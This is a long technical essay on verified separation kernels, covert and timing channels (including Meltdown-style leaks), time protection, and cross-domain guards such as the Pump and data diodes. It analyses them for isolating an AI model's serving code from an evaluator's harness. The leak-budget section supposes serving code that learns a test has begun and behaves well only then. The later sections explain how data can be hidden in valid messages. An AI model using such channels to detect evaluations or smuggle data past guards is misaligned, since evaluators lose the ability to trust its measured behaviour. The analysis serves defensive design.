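seL4 is a general-purpose microkernel, a small kernel that leaves services such as file storage to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always behaves as its specification permits. The work took about 25 person-years. Zhao reports that the developers found 16 bugs by testing and another 144 while verifying the C code. This is why seL4's developers call the kernel "bug free", though only with respect to its specification.

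That proof left open whether the specification prevents information leaks. Murray and colleagues added a scheduler that gives each partition fixed turns, and in 2013 proved a form of intransitive noninterference called nonleakage. This property compares two starting states instead of deleting actions. If the states agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every partition that may influence partition p during the next n steps, then p's contents must be the same in both cases after those steps. This form suits a kernel with a fixed schedule, because only the partitions' contents need to stay secret, not when they run.

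Murray and colleagues proved this for the specification and used the 2009 result to extend it to all 8,830 lines of C. But a specification may leave a choice open, such as which of two free identifiers the kernel hands out. The C code then meets the specification with either one, even if the choice depends on another partition's secrets. So they had to rewrite the specification to remove every open choice that a program could observe, which took 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The security proof itself took 26, and the scheduler two.

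The proof exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that drops its reference can detect whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by having the start-up program keep a spare copy of every reference that crosses between partitions, in a place no partition can reach. Delivering device interrupts also leaked information, so they banned all interrupts except the timer's and required drivers to keep checking their devices instead.

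Their model of the attacker suits rivals well. They assumed that every program that runs after start-up is malicious, that these programs conspire, and that the attacker knows all the code and the whole configuration. Their assumptions about the machine suit an AI evaluation less well:

- The compiler, 450 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all work correctly.
- The machine has a single processor core.
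- No device uses direct memory access.
- The channels between partitions never change after start-up.

The theorem doesn't apply as a whole to a server that runs a large model, because such a server has many cores and needs direct memory access.

Later work has removed some of the other assumptions. An overview by Klein, Andronick and colleagues includes a proof that seL4's binary code, the form the processor runs, correctly implements the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler for that version of the kernel. The overview also includes upper limits on how long kernel operations take, and a program that sets up partitions automatically. The seL4 project has since repeated the correctness proof for 64-bit RISC-V and Arm processors.

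Much smaller kernels have also been verified. The US Naval Research Laboratory verified its ED kernel in eleven weeks, partly by setting aside code that didn't correspond to any behaviour in the specification. Researchers working directly on the binary of PROSPER, a kernel for exactly two partitions, found that it failed to clear some registers after start-up and restored some processor flags incorrectly when it switched partitions.

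| Kernel | Code | Level of the proof | Published effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMP7G | Microcode | Line-by-line model of the microcode | — |
| INTEGRITY-178B | C and hardware-dependent code | Hand-written model of the C; the rest reviewed by hand | — |
| ED | About 3,000 lines of C and assembly | Specification, then matched to annotated code | 11 weeks |
| PROSPER | 600 lines of C, 150 of assembly | Binary | — |
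| seL4 | 8,830 lines of C | C, and later binary | 25 person-years for correctness, then 51 person-months for information flow |

### Covert channels in an avionics standard

An attempted proof can also show where a design leaks. ARINC 653, the standard that governs how partitioning kernels in aircraft serve their programs, was written mainly with safety in mind. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication*, wrote a mathematical model of the standard's communication services and tried to prove that it kept partitions apart, looking for a leak wherever a proof failed. For each operation, they had to show that it affects only partitions the running partition is allowed to influence, and that its effect on a partition depends only on data allowed to reach that partition.

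The most important leak involves message queues. Suppose the configuration lets partition A send messages to partition B but not the reverse. A sends until the queue is full and the kernel reports an error. A's next attempt succeeds only if B has since removed a message, so B can send A one bit at a time by choosing whether to remove one. Zhao and colleagues found this leak in the standard and in two open-source kernels, XtratuM and POK.

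The kernel could avoid the leak with a queue of unlimited length, but then a hostile sender could use up the machine's memory. It could also make the sender wait, but Zhao and colleagues ruled that out in their design. Their kernel silently discards messages when the queue is full. This stops the leak because the sender never learns whether its message arrived, but it also makes delivery unreliable. seL4 has the same difficulty with messages for which the sender waits, and Murray and colleagues treated any such connection as two-way.

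Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, extended the model to cover processes inside partitions and also read the source code of Wind River's commercial VxWorks 653. The whole effort took about 12 person-months, and it brought the number of channels to six:

| Channel | How it leaks | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Full queue | The sender can tell whether the receiver has taken a message | The standard, VxWorks 653, XtratuM and POK |
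| Unchecked port numbers | A program can guess the number of another partition's port and use it | The standard and VxWorks 653 |
| Unchecked process numbers | A program can start or stop another partition's processes | The standard and VxWorks 653 |
| Shared supply of port numbers | One partition's new ports change the numbers that others get | VxWorks 653; possible under the standard |
| Shared supply of process numbers | The same, for processes | Possible under the standard |
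| Scheduling by priority | A busy partition delays less important ones | Possible in VxWorks 653 and XtratuM, through optional schedulers |

Zhao and colleagues rated the full queue and the two unchecked numbers as high risks. A kernel can stop programs from using guessed numbers by checking that each port or process belongs to the partition requesting it. The shared supplies of numbers leak information very slowly, because a program has to exhaust a supply to send a single bit.

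These findings come from reading code and working out attacks on paper, not from attacking running aircraft systems. Wind River sells VxWorks 653 for safety and VxWorks MILS for secrecy. But the code complied with a respected standard, and people had relied on it for years. Two governments that chose a kernel for its good safety record could inherit leaks of this kind.

### Why timing escapes the proofs

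These proofs model a machine as a series of states, with one step leading from each to the next. A step that takes 300 nanoseconds is modelled the same way as one that takes three. A program's view includes its registers and memory but not the exact time its instructions took, so a program with an accurate clock can distinguish runs that are identical in the model. Murray and colleagues modelled time only as a series of timer ticks, and they state plainly that their proof establishes little about timing channels.

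Real machines leak information through timing because programs share hardware, such as caches, that keeps traces of what they did. Suppose the harness and the serving code take turns on one core. The harness first fills the cache with its own data. During its turn, the serving code replaces some of that data. The harness then times how long it takes to read everything back, and the slow reads show which parts of the cache the serving code used. The serving code can send a message by choosing which parts to use. A program that isn't designed to leak can also reveal a secret if its memory accesses depend on that secret.

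Branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next so that the processor can start early, also retain traces of earlier programs. A bus, which carries data between processor cores and memory, retains no traces but still leaks information. If a program on one core transfers a lot of data, a program on another core can detect the slowdown in its own transfers.

seL4's fixed schedule had a timing fault too. The kernel ignores interrupts while it works, so a partition that asks for a long operation just before its turn ends can start the next partition's turn late. Murray and colleagues suggested refusing kernel services near the end of each turn. For caches, they suggested emptying them at every switch or dividing them between partitions. Each remedy costs speed, so they left the choice to whoever builds a particular system. Another approach, which the designers of the VAX security kernel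 tried, is to blur the clocks that programs can read.

### The processor flaws of 2018

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit speculative execution. A modern processor executes some instructions before it has determined whether they should run, and cancels the results if they should not have. The cancelled work can leave traces in the cache. Until then, designers could reasonably hope that timing channels mattered only when a program cooperated in the leak or used memory in a pattern that depended on its secrets.

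In Meltdown, a program tries to read memory without permission. The processor blocks the read, but on the affected chips the next few instructions can use the forbidden value first. If the value is one byte, a number from 0 to 255, the attacker's instructions use it to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory and load the data there. The processor then cancels the effects of these instructions, except that the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest read reveals the byte. The researchers read memory at around 500 kilobytes a second this way. In Spectre, the attacker instead trains the branch predictor so that the victim's own code briefly executes the wrong path and leaves a trace of its secrets.

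Meltdown undermined one of the reasons for trusting the seL4 theorem in practice, though it did not refute the theorem, which had never covered timing. Murray and colleagues assumed that a program can use only its registers and the memory it has permission to read. On a chip with the Meltdown flaw, a program with a precise clock can learn the contents of other memory, even if the kernel contains no mistakes.

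Intel's SGX enclaves had the same weakness. In August 2018 researchers announced Foreshadow, a related attack that read data from the enclaves and extracted the keys a chip uses to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation about what code is running. Intel issued fixes, but two rivals relying on enclaves would have to expect more flaws like it.

### Time protection

Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser (2019), in *Time Protection*, argued that operating systems should control timing channels as routinely as they control access to memory. They built a version of seL4 that does this by dividing hardware between partitions where it can and resetting it where it can't. When the processor switches partitions, the kernel empties the small caches and predictors inside the core. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the time needed to empty a cache depends on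 what the previous program left there. Each partition gets its own area of the large cache, and also its own copy of the kernel because even shared kernel code leaves traces in a cache.

They tested the design on an Intel and an Arm processor. In one experiment, a program signalled by making one of three kernel calls or doing nothing, which can convey at most two bits per signal. On the Intel machine, another program recovered about 0.8 bits per signal from its own timing with the ordinary kernel, and less than a thousandth of a bit with time protection. The protection slowed a set of standard programs by a few percent on average.

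One channel on the Intel chip stayed open, at around 0.05 bits per signal. Ge and colleagues traced it mainly to the prefetcher, which loads data it predicts a program will need, and which software could not fully reset. Their design also doesn't stop programs on different cores from signalling through a shared bus. They concluded that chip makers need to give operating systems a way to reset or divide every shared part. Wistoff and colleagues demonstrated one approach in 2021 by adding a single instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction closed all five channels they had measured.

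Heiser, Klein and Murray argued in 2019 that a proof of time protection doesn't need exact instruction timings, which chip makers don't publish. It only has to show that each shared part is either divided between partitions or reset before a switch, and that every switch takes a fixed time. In 2023 Sison and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof along these lines for a generic model of an operating system. Buckley and colleagues formalised the hardware mechanisms so that the result could be linked to seL4's existing proofs. These proofs concern models of the hardware, so they hold for a real chip only if the chip resets everything its maker says it does.

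### How much could a slow channel carry?

No one is likely to close every covert channel on a fast commercial machine, so the two sides would have to decide how much leakage they can accept. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, lists covert channel rates below 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings and a rate of 100 bits a second as high, since that was about the speed of many computer terminals at the time.

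A leak budget is the rate of a channel multiplied by the time it stays open. A channel that carries r bits a second leaks B bytes in 8B/r seconds. The times in the table are for a channel that runs without errors or pauses.

| Secret | Size | At 1 bit a second | At 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a test has begun | 1 bit | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 4 min 16 s | 2.6 seconds |
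| 1,000 test questions of 324 characters each | 324 kB | 30 days | 7 h 12 min |
| The weights of a large model | 1 TB | About 250,000 years | About 2,500 years |

A slow channel is therefore a much greater danger to keys and test questions than to whole weights, because sending a terabyte in 30 days would require about 3.1 million bits a second. But the weights are safe only while the channel is slow. At 500 kilobytes a second, the rate of the Meltdown attack, a program could read a terabyte in about 23 days, though it would still need an equally fast way to get the data out of the machine.

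Small leaks are a greater danger to the evaluator. The owner can prepare for a question without seeing its full text, because a few words may reveal its subject. Inside the enclave, even a single bit can matter if it signals to the serving code that a test has begun and that it should behave well. Shorter sessions limit the total amount leaked. At 1 bit a second, a one-day session leaks at most 10.8 kilobytes, or about 33 of the questions in the table.

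The owner's weights are also less secure than the table suggests, because they would probably arrive encrypted through equipment that someone else controls. An evaluator who kept a copy of the encrypted file would need only the key, which would take 4 minutes and 16 seconds to leak at a rate the Orange Book considered acceptable. The owner can reduce this risk by having the serving code erase the key after loading the weights and before any of the evaluator's code runs.

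## How does a guard decide what may cross?

Even if a separation kernel sends every message through the guard, the guard must still decide correctly whether each one may cross. This is difficult because the decision depends on what the message means. Guard builders usually restrict and simplify what people may send until fairly simple checks are enough, and rarely try to write software that understands messages.

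### Access, transfer and multilevel solutions

Adam divides cross-domain solutions into three types. An access solution only shows the user a picture of the lower network's screen, but the user could still type a secret into that network by hand. Agencies have deployed more access solutions than any other type. A multilevel solution stores documents or database records of several levels and gives readers access according to the labels. A transfer solution moves data between domains, in one direction or both, and the guard is the part that decides what passes. The types often work together. For example, when an official lowers a document's classification in a multilevel store, a transfer solution usually changes the label.

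A guard resembles a firewall, but Adam lists several differences. A firewall normally connects networks at the same security level and closes only the dangerous routes, whereas a guard connects networks at different levels and starts with every route closed, then opens a few. Most firewalls check packets, the small units in which networks carry data, mainly at the level of network protocols and then forward them. A guard forwards no packets; it examines the content that the application will use, and may change that content or its label. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency, likewise says that nothing flows between the domains unless it conforms to the security policy.

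### A fuel order on its way out

Consider the planning office's fuel order, which has to travel from the Secret network to a civilian supplier. Suppose the guard accepts orders with a classification label and four fields:

| Field | What the guard accepts | Valid values |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | One of four grades | 4 |
| Quantity | 1,000 to 20,000 litres, in whole thousands | 20 |
| Depot | One of eight listed depots | 8 |
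| Delivery date | Any of the next 14 days | 14 |

The order's route through the guard can follow the design in Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a company that makes guards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, developed its 13 principles through pilots with public and private bodies and tests by commercial laboratories, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*.

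The planner's computer connects to a server on the Secret side of the guard, and the connection ends there. The server extracts the order, notes the few facts about the connection that the other side needs, and discards the packets. Engineers call this a protocol break. An attack or a secret hidden in the packet headers cannot reach the supplier, because the headers are discarded with the packets.

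Next, the server parses the order, sorting the file's contents into fields. It compares these with a schema, an exact description of a valid order. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, gives typical rules in its security manual: numeric fields may contain only numbers, other fields may contain only a defined set of characters, and content must stay within set lengths. The guard would reject an order for 4,500 litres, or one with a fifth field. On systems classified Confidential or higher, the manual requires agencies to block whatever fails validation.

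The guard then checks that the label permits release to the supplier, and searches any text for forbidden terms, such as the operation's code name. These checks are good at catching honest mistakes but much weaker against a Trojan horse, which can attach a false label. A keyword search also misses a secret that someone has paraphrased or encoded. The fuel order has no free text, which is safer than allowing text and searching it.

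If the order passes, the server copies its values into a plain intermediate structure, which separate hardware checks. A second server on the supplier's side then builds a new order from that structure and sends it over a new connection. Only the values cross, not the original file. Everfox's device can also process each item separately and clear the memory afterwards, so one hostile file can't affect the next.

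### Human review and failed checks

None of these checks can determine whether anyone meant to order fuel. For exports from Secret and Top Secret systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) therefore recommends that a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, review and authorise the data first. New Zealand's GCSB (2025) requires agencies to keep a strictly limited list of people who may do this. The reviewer can sign the order digitally, and the signature will not match if anyone later alters the order. Australia's control *ISM-0669* requires staff who export data manually from these systems to validate the signatures and run keyword checks on all text.

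A reviewer approves what the screen shows, so hostile software on the reviewer's computer could display one order and submit another for signature. People also can't review a vehicle's position report every second, so officials approve the rules for such traffic in advance and the guard applies them automatically.

If data fails a check, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends quarantining it until someone approves or rejects it. In Everfox's design, a file that the first server can't parse never reaches the checking hardware. If the hardware receives invalid data, it drops the stream, and the servers on either side log the problem.

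The guard's administrators must also decide how much to tell the sender about a rejection. A detailed explanation helps an honest planner fix a mistake, but it also helps an attacker work out the rules. If the sender is on the lower network, the explanation is itself a message from high to low. Everfox lets administrators configure the amount of detail.

### Why documents are harder than forms

A PDF or word-processor file can contain thousands of parts, including fonts, images, links, scripts, earlier drafts and other files. Any of these could conceal an outgoing secret or an incoming attack, and a human reviewer normally sees only the printed page.

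Two programs may also read the same file differently. Suppose a file gives an image's length as 100 bytes, but the marker that ends the image comes after 150. The guard's parser might stop after 100 bytes and find nothing wrong, while the recipient's program continues to the marker and processes 50 bytes that nobody checked. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, guidance from the US defence research agency DARPA, says a format's designers must declare every relationship between its parts, such as that between the declared and actual lengths. Bratus warns that if designers assume a relationship but never check it, some program will eventually act on it, and an attacker can probably exploit that program.

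A checker that examines all these parts becomes large and complicated, and attackers can then target it. Everfox acknowledges that a flaw in how a checker handles invalid PDF data could give an attacker a way in.

Antivirus software doesn't solve the problem, because it mainly looks for known signs of malicious content. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure for a rival approach, also points out that antivirus tools need an open channel for updates, which is a risk on an isolated network.

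### Transforming a file and verifying the result

The alternative is content disarm and reconstruction, in which software treats every file as hostile, extracts the information people need, and builds a new file from it. The software doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it doesn't copy the parts of the file that usually contain attacks. Embedded files go through the same process, and Everfox's device removes any embedded part it can't extract and transform.

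The extraction software must still open the hostile file, so a careful designer assumes that an attacker may take over the software. Everfox runs it on a separate server, which can reach the other side only through the checking hardware. This hardware is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. It accepts only the simple intermediate structure, which fixed circuits can check completely without running any software, so the program that builds the new file never receives malformed data.

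Extracting a document's contents and rebuilding it protects the recipient's software, but doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. An attacker who controls the extraction server could change an order from 2,000 litres to 20,000, and the hardware would accept either figure. Everfox acknowledges that its extraction and building software doesn't detect extra data that someone is trying to smuggle out. Rebuilding a document removes a secret hidden in an unused part of the file, but not one hidden in the visible text.

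There is little public evidence on how well these tools work. Tutin, writing for Glasswall, which sells them, quotes the US National Security Agency's cross-domain office as saying that government and commercial tests found content disarm highly effective. This is weak evidence because it is a favourable verdict quoted by a seller. Buyers would need to know how many malicious files the testers tried, how many survived, and how many harmless files were damaged.

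The NCSC built the same idea into its pattern for safely importing data. According to Tutin, the pattern recommends converting complex formats into simple ones that a machine can verify, and preventing active code from running at the destination. Exports need different precautions because the main danger is a leak. The NCSC's principles for exports, as Everfox lists them, include sending as little data as possible, tying the data to a specific authorisation, and matching responses with requests. A guard that matches responses with requests can refuse a reply that no one requested.

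The NCSC revised this advice in 2026. *Cyber security* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that six new design principles replace the older ones for new systems. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* adds that the NCSC is phasing out the original import and export patterns in favour of new ones. The new guidance keeps the pipeline, a sequence of functions that build confidence in data as it moves. But the NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against relying on a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk.

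### Four rules for filters

In the United States, the National Security Agency sets the requirements through its Raise the Bar programme. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the programme is meant to cover every cross-domain solution that protects American classified information or is sold for export. Green Hills Software dates the first version to 2018, and Adam says the office updates the programme every year.

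Its best-known principle has the abbreviation RAIN, which Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* spells out:

- Redundant: if one part fails, the controls elsewhere in the guard still work.
- Always invoked: every message goes through the checks, even if it comes from a trusted sender.
- Independent: designers build each function separately, so that one flaw doesn't disable several of them.
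- Non-bypassable: no route through the data, the hardware or the building avoids the checks.

Two of these rules also appear in NEAT, the list of requirements for MILS components. But NEAT also requires a component to be simple enough for people to examine thoroughly, and a filter for photographs or office documents is usually far too complicated for that. RAIN partly makes up for this by having two different filters check the same data.

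*Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, a checklist from the guard maker Forcepoint, interprets RAIN as two independent filters for each data type. The *Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms* control from NIST, the American standards agency, gives the example of two image filters that run as separate processes and use JPEG software from different vendors.

Suppose each filter misses one malicious image in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same image with probability

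0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one time in ten thousand. If both use the same faulty JPEG library, they miss the same images, and the second filter adds nothing. Real pairs probably fall somewhere between these figures, because different programmers often make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a format.

Some newer guards follow these rules from the start. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* (2021) describes one designed around Raise the Bar. Its filters are modular so that operators can quickly add new kinds of transfer, but each module adds code that someone has to test.

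### The Turnstile guard

Rockwell Collins's *Turnstile* guard, which predates Raise the Bar, shows how hardware can make a small filter hard to bypass. The core guard function has its own partition on the AAMP7G processor.

A guard must also handle network protocols, which need a lot of complicated code. Turnstile's designers moved this code to separate computers, called offload engines, that run SELinux, a version of Linux with stricter access controls. These computers connect to the AAMP7G through data-moving hardware simple enough for engineers to analyse. Customers may write their own programs for the offload engines without putting the core guard function at risk.

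Suppose the fuel order passes through such a guard, with one offload engine facing each network. The engine on the Secret side handles the connection and extracts the order. The data-moving hardware carries the order to the guard partition, which checks it against the rules. If the order is approved, the hardware carries it to the other engine for delivery. An attacker who takes over the first engine can submit any order, but every order still has to pass the guard partition.

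With this arrangement, the core check always runs and cannot be bypassed, as long as the hardware and configuration are correct. The engineers analysed the guard function with ACL2 and SPARK, a programming language and toolset for proving programs correct. They relied on thorough analysis of one small function, while Raise the Bar later emphasised several independent filters. Thorough analysis suits fixed-format messages, and multiple filters suit documents that are too complicated to analyse fully.

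In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues applied a similar idea to cloud computers. Their design runs on seL4 and puts the more secret side's data and computation in the processor's protected environment. They call it the first cross-domain solution with a formally verified trusted computing base, although Turnstile already used a processor with a proven kernel. They are more persuasive when they complain that other products' specifications and test results can't be independently checked.

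### Data diodes

If data has to move in only one direction, engineers can remove the return path with a data diode, which is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so even software that an attacker fully controls can't send data back along the fibre. A diode from the unclassified network to the Secret one could deliver the planners' weather reports without giving the Secret network a path for leaking data back.

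A diode doesn't inspect what passes through it, so it will carry malware upward as readily as legitimate data. Guards therefore combine diodes with filters. Everfox's device has two one-way paths on separate circuit boards, one for imports and one for exports, each with its own checks. Together they form a two-way connection, so its security again depends on the filters.

The other disadvantage is that the sender cannot confirm that a message arrived. On an ordinary network, the receiver returns an acknowledgement, and the sender repeats any message that goes unacknowledged. A diode blocks acknowledgements, so the sender can only transmit extra copies. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three of three copies is one in a billion. But if the receiving computer is down for an hour, it will probably miss all three.

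*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, examines this problem for a sending network, Low, and a receiving network, High. Low can write into High's memory without a reply, or High can read from Low's memory whenever it chooses. In both cases Low doesn't know when it can safely delete a message.

### How an acknowledgement leaks

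Acknowledgements solve the reliability problem, but their timing can leak information from High to Low. For example, a Trojan horse in High could delay an acknowledgement by τ, the shortest possible delay, to send a 0, or by 2τ to send a 1.

To find the capacity, Kang and Moskowitz counted how many different sequences High could send in a total time k. The last delay in a sequence is either τ or 2τ, so the number of sequences N(k) satisfies

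N(k) = N(k − τ) + N(k − 2τ).

This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor close to (1 + √5)/2 at each step. The capacity is therefore

C = (1/τ) log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69/τ.

If τ is one millisecond, High can leak about 694 bits a second. If it can also use delays of 3τ, 4τ and so on, the capacity approaches 1/τ, or 1,000 bits a second, which is ten times the rate that the Orange Book calls high.

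The guard could reduce the leak by releasing acknowledgements only at fixed one-second intervals. High could then choose only whether one goes out at each interval, which carries at most one bit a second. But Low could send only one message a second instead of up to a thousand. Acknowledging on a schedule that High can't influence would close the channel, but the schedule would have to be slow enough for High to keep up even when High is at its slowest.

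### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz wanted reliable delivery without such a large loss of speed, so they put a trusted device called the Pump between the two networks. The Pump stores Low's message in a buffer and acknowledges it without waiting for High to read it. It delivers the message to High separately and keeps its copy until High confirms receipt, so Low can safely delete a message once the Pump has acknowledged it. With permanent storage and message numbers, the system can also recover from a crash without losing or duplicating messages.

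While the buffer has space, the Pump's acknowledgements to Low take a fixed time and reveal nothing about High. When the buffer is full, the Pump can't accept another message until High removes one. Two cooperating Trojan horses can therefore fill the buffer and use each removal as a signal. Zhao and colleagues later found the same leak in the message queues of aircraft kernels.

The Pump weakens this signal by adding random delays to the acknowledgements. It bases the average delay on High's recent response times, so Low slows down when High does and the buffer rarely fills. High can still influence the acknowledgements Low receives, but only by shifting the average delay, which the random variation partly hides.

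Suppose the Pump averages High's last 30 response times. If High takes twice as long to respond to one message, the average rises by about 3 percent. Low could hardly detect this if the random delays typically vary by as much as their average. To double the average, High has to take twice as long 30 times in a row. As a rough estimate, averaging reduces the leak to a thirtieth of its former rate or less.

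A longer averaging period reduces the leak further, but it also makes the Pump slower to adapt to real changes in High's speed, so the Pump needs a larger buffer. Kang and Moskowitz concluded that, when there is no Trojan horse, the protection does not change the average delays for Low and High. They called the result "quasi-secure" because some leakage remains. The laboratory later built the device, as Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck recount in *The Pump*.

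Another way to limit the feedback is to make it coarse. In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues presented a variant called the Quantized Pump, which changes Low's sending rate in fixed steps. If the Pump can signal Low only to speed up, slow down or continue, and only once every ten seconds, each signal carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. The leak is easy to calculate, but Low may send at the wrong speed for a while.

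### The space inside a valid message

All these methods control the route, format or timing of messages, but a hostile program can also hide information in the values of permitted fields. Ulm University's catalogue of hiding techniques calls this state or value modulation.

If a guard would accept any of N messages, the choice among them can carry up to log₂(N) bits. The fuel order has 4 × 20 × 8 × 14 = 8,960 valid forms, so each order can carry about 13 bits. A Trojan horse could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 20 orders, although somebody would probably notice the unusual deliveries. If the administrators added a 200-character comment field with an alphabet of 64 characters, each order could carry another 1,200 bits, enough for four keys.

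Automatic reports give a hostile program many more chances. Suppose a truck sends its latitude and longitude once a second. The recipients need three decimal places of a degree, which locate it to within about 110 metres from north to south, but the format allows six. The program can report the first three decimals correctly and use the other three for a code. The two coordinates then have six surplus digits between them, which carry

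log₂(10⁶) ≈ 19.9 bits a report.

Over an hour, that comes to 3,600 × 19.9 / 8, or about 9,000 bytes, which is enough for 27 secret test questions of 324 characters each. Every report is valid and accurate, so a second independent filter that applies the same rules would pass it too.

The guard can remove this channel by truncating each coordinate to three decimal places, so that recipients see the same report whatever the program puts in the surplus digits. Rounding to the nearest value also works. The surplus digits can then change the last remaining digit, but they can't increase the number of possible reports.

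The remaining digits can still carry hidden data. An area one degree on each side contains 1,000 × 1,000 possible positions, so a program that reports false positions can again send about 20 bits per report. The recipients would notice a truck that jumped across the area every second, but a program could be less conspicuous by shifting each coordinate by at most one step. Any three consecutive values leave the remainders 0, 1 and 2, in some order, when divided by three. The program can therefore choose the remainder in each coordinate, and an accomplice can read it without knowing the truck's true position. The two remainders allow nine combinations, or about 3.2 bits per report, which at one report a second comes to about 1.4 kilobytes an hour.

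The guard can't correct these small errors unless it has another source for the truck's position, but it can reduce the leak to about 24 bytes an hour by passing only one report a minute. Engineers can also connect a trusted satellite receiver directly to the guard, so that the hostile program no longer supplies the coordinates.

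## How were these systems certified, and why did the kernel scheme end?

The buyer of a guard or a separation kernel usually can't tell whether it works as its maker claims. A flawed one may leak for years without any sign, and few buyers have the source code or the skill to search it for flaws, so governments examine these products for them. The United States certified each kernel as a finished product, in one fixed version, and withdrew the requirements after four years. It still approves guards one installation at a time and keeps testing them.

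### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The Orange Book, which the Defense Department adopted as a standard in 1985, ranked systems on a single scale from D, for those that met no higher class, up to A1. Systems in the C classes let users decide who could read their files, and systems in the B classes also enforced classification labels. Class A1 required almost no functions beyond those of the class below it, but much stronger evidence. Developers had to write a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal specification of the system, prove that the specification satisfied the model, and show by less formal arguments that the code matched the specification. They also had to search for covert channels and protect the product from tampering during delivery.

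The National Computer Security Center, a part of NSA, ran the evaluations. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to reach A1, and Aesec's GEMSOS reached it later. The evaluators considered hardware and software together. In a description of GEMSOS that Aesec quotes, they wrote that its Intel processors divide memory into segments and isolate the kernel with four privilege levels.

These systems did not sell well against ordinary computers. According to *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on an NSA project to run several networks' desktops on one PC, the evaluation programme produced many high-assurance platforms, but none could cope with the arrival of the Internet. During the 1990s even national security agencies bought cheap Windows workstations, despite repeated assessments that this harmed security.

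The Orange Book also tied a product's functions to the strength of the evidence for them. A data diode has no users or labels, so it fitted none of the higher classes, however carefully its engineers had built it. The Common Criteria, which the United States, Canada and several European countries developed in the 1990s to replace their separate schemes, allows any set of functions to have weak or strong evidence. It uses two documents and a scale:

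- A protection profile sets requirements for a class of products, such as separation kernels, without describing any particular one.
- A security target states the requirements for one vendor's product.
- The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, determines how rigorously the evaluators examine the product.

Evaluators' tasks have changed somewhat between versions of the standard, but they build up roughly like this:

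| Level | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Compares the product with a description of its functions, runs some tests and looks up publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | Reads an outline of the design, repeats some of the developer's tests and tries simple attacks |
| EAL3 | Checks that the tests cover all the security functions, and that the developer controls changes to the product and protects the place where people work on it |
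| EAL4 | Reads the detailed design and some of the source code, and tries harder attacks |
| EAL5 | Examines a design written in a more precise notation, and tries attacks that need moderate skill and resources |
| EAL6 | Compares the design with all the source code, and attacks the product as a skilled and well-equipped opponent would |
| EAL7 | Checks mathematical specifications and proofs about the design, and repeats all the developer's tests |

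A careful company can often get an existing product through EAL4. Above that, it usually has to design the product for evaluation from the start. A high level means that evaluators have closely examined whatever the security target claims. It doesn't mean that the product has many security functions, or the right ones for a particular buyer.

In the United States, vendors hire commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a programme that NSA manages, approves the laboratories, reviews their findings and issues the certificates. At EAL5 and above, NSA also takes part in the evaluation, according to Aviation Today.

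### Writing a profile for separation kernels

In 2003 NSA called planning meetings about a protection profile for separation kernels. It then assigned the writing to a small team from MITRE and the Naval Postgraduate School, which started from an unpublished draft by members of The Open Group, an industry consortium. Levin and colleagues, who made up the team, say the work took four years because they had to invent requirements that the Common Criteria lacked, including some for hardware and least privilege.

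It was the first profile for high robustness that the American government had approved. Nguyen, Levin and Irvine explain in *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* that high robustness is the highest of three American grades, meant for valuable data that extremely sophisticated and well-funded attackers may try to obtain.

Late in the project, the team had to rewrite the rule for when information may flow. The original rule required permission from both tables in the kernel's configuration, one for partitions and one for individual programs. In August 2006 the team changed the rule to let vendors enforce either table alone. In September NSA told the team to let the program table override the partition table, an order of priority similar to that of file permissions in some ordinary operating systems. Levin and colleagues thought this order was arbitrary, and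 that a profile should specify what a kernel must achieve and leave the method to its builders.

The final rule, of October 2006, was a compromise. A kernel may enforce the partition policy, the program policy or both, and a flow must satisfy each policy that is switched on:

- The partition policy requires the partition table to say "allow".
- The program policy requires the program table to say "allow", or to have no entry while the partition table says "allow".

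Suppose an enclave's partition table bars the serving code's partition from sending anything to the network partition. Someone then mistakenly adds a program table entry that lets a logging program in the serving code's partition write to a network buffer. The original rule blocks the write. The final rule also blocks it if the partition policy is on, but if only the program policy is on, the mistake opens a path to the network.

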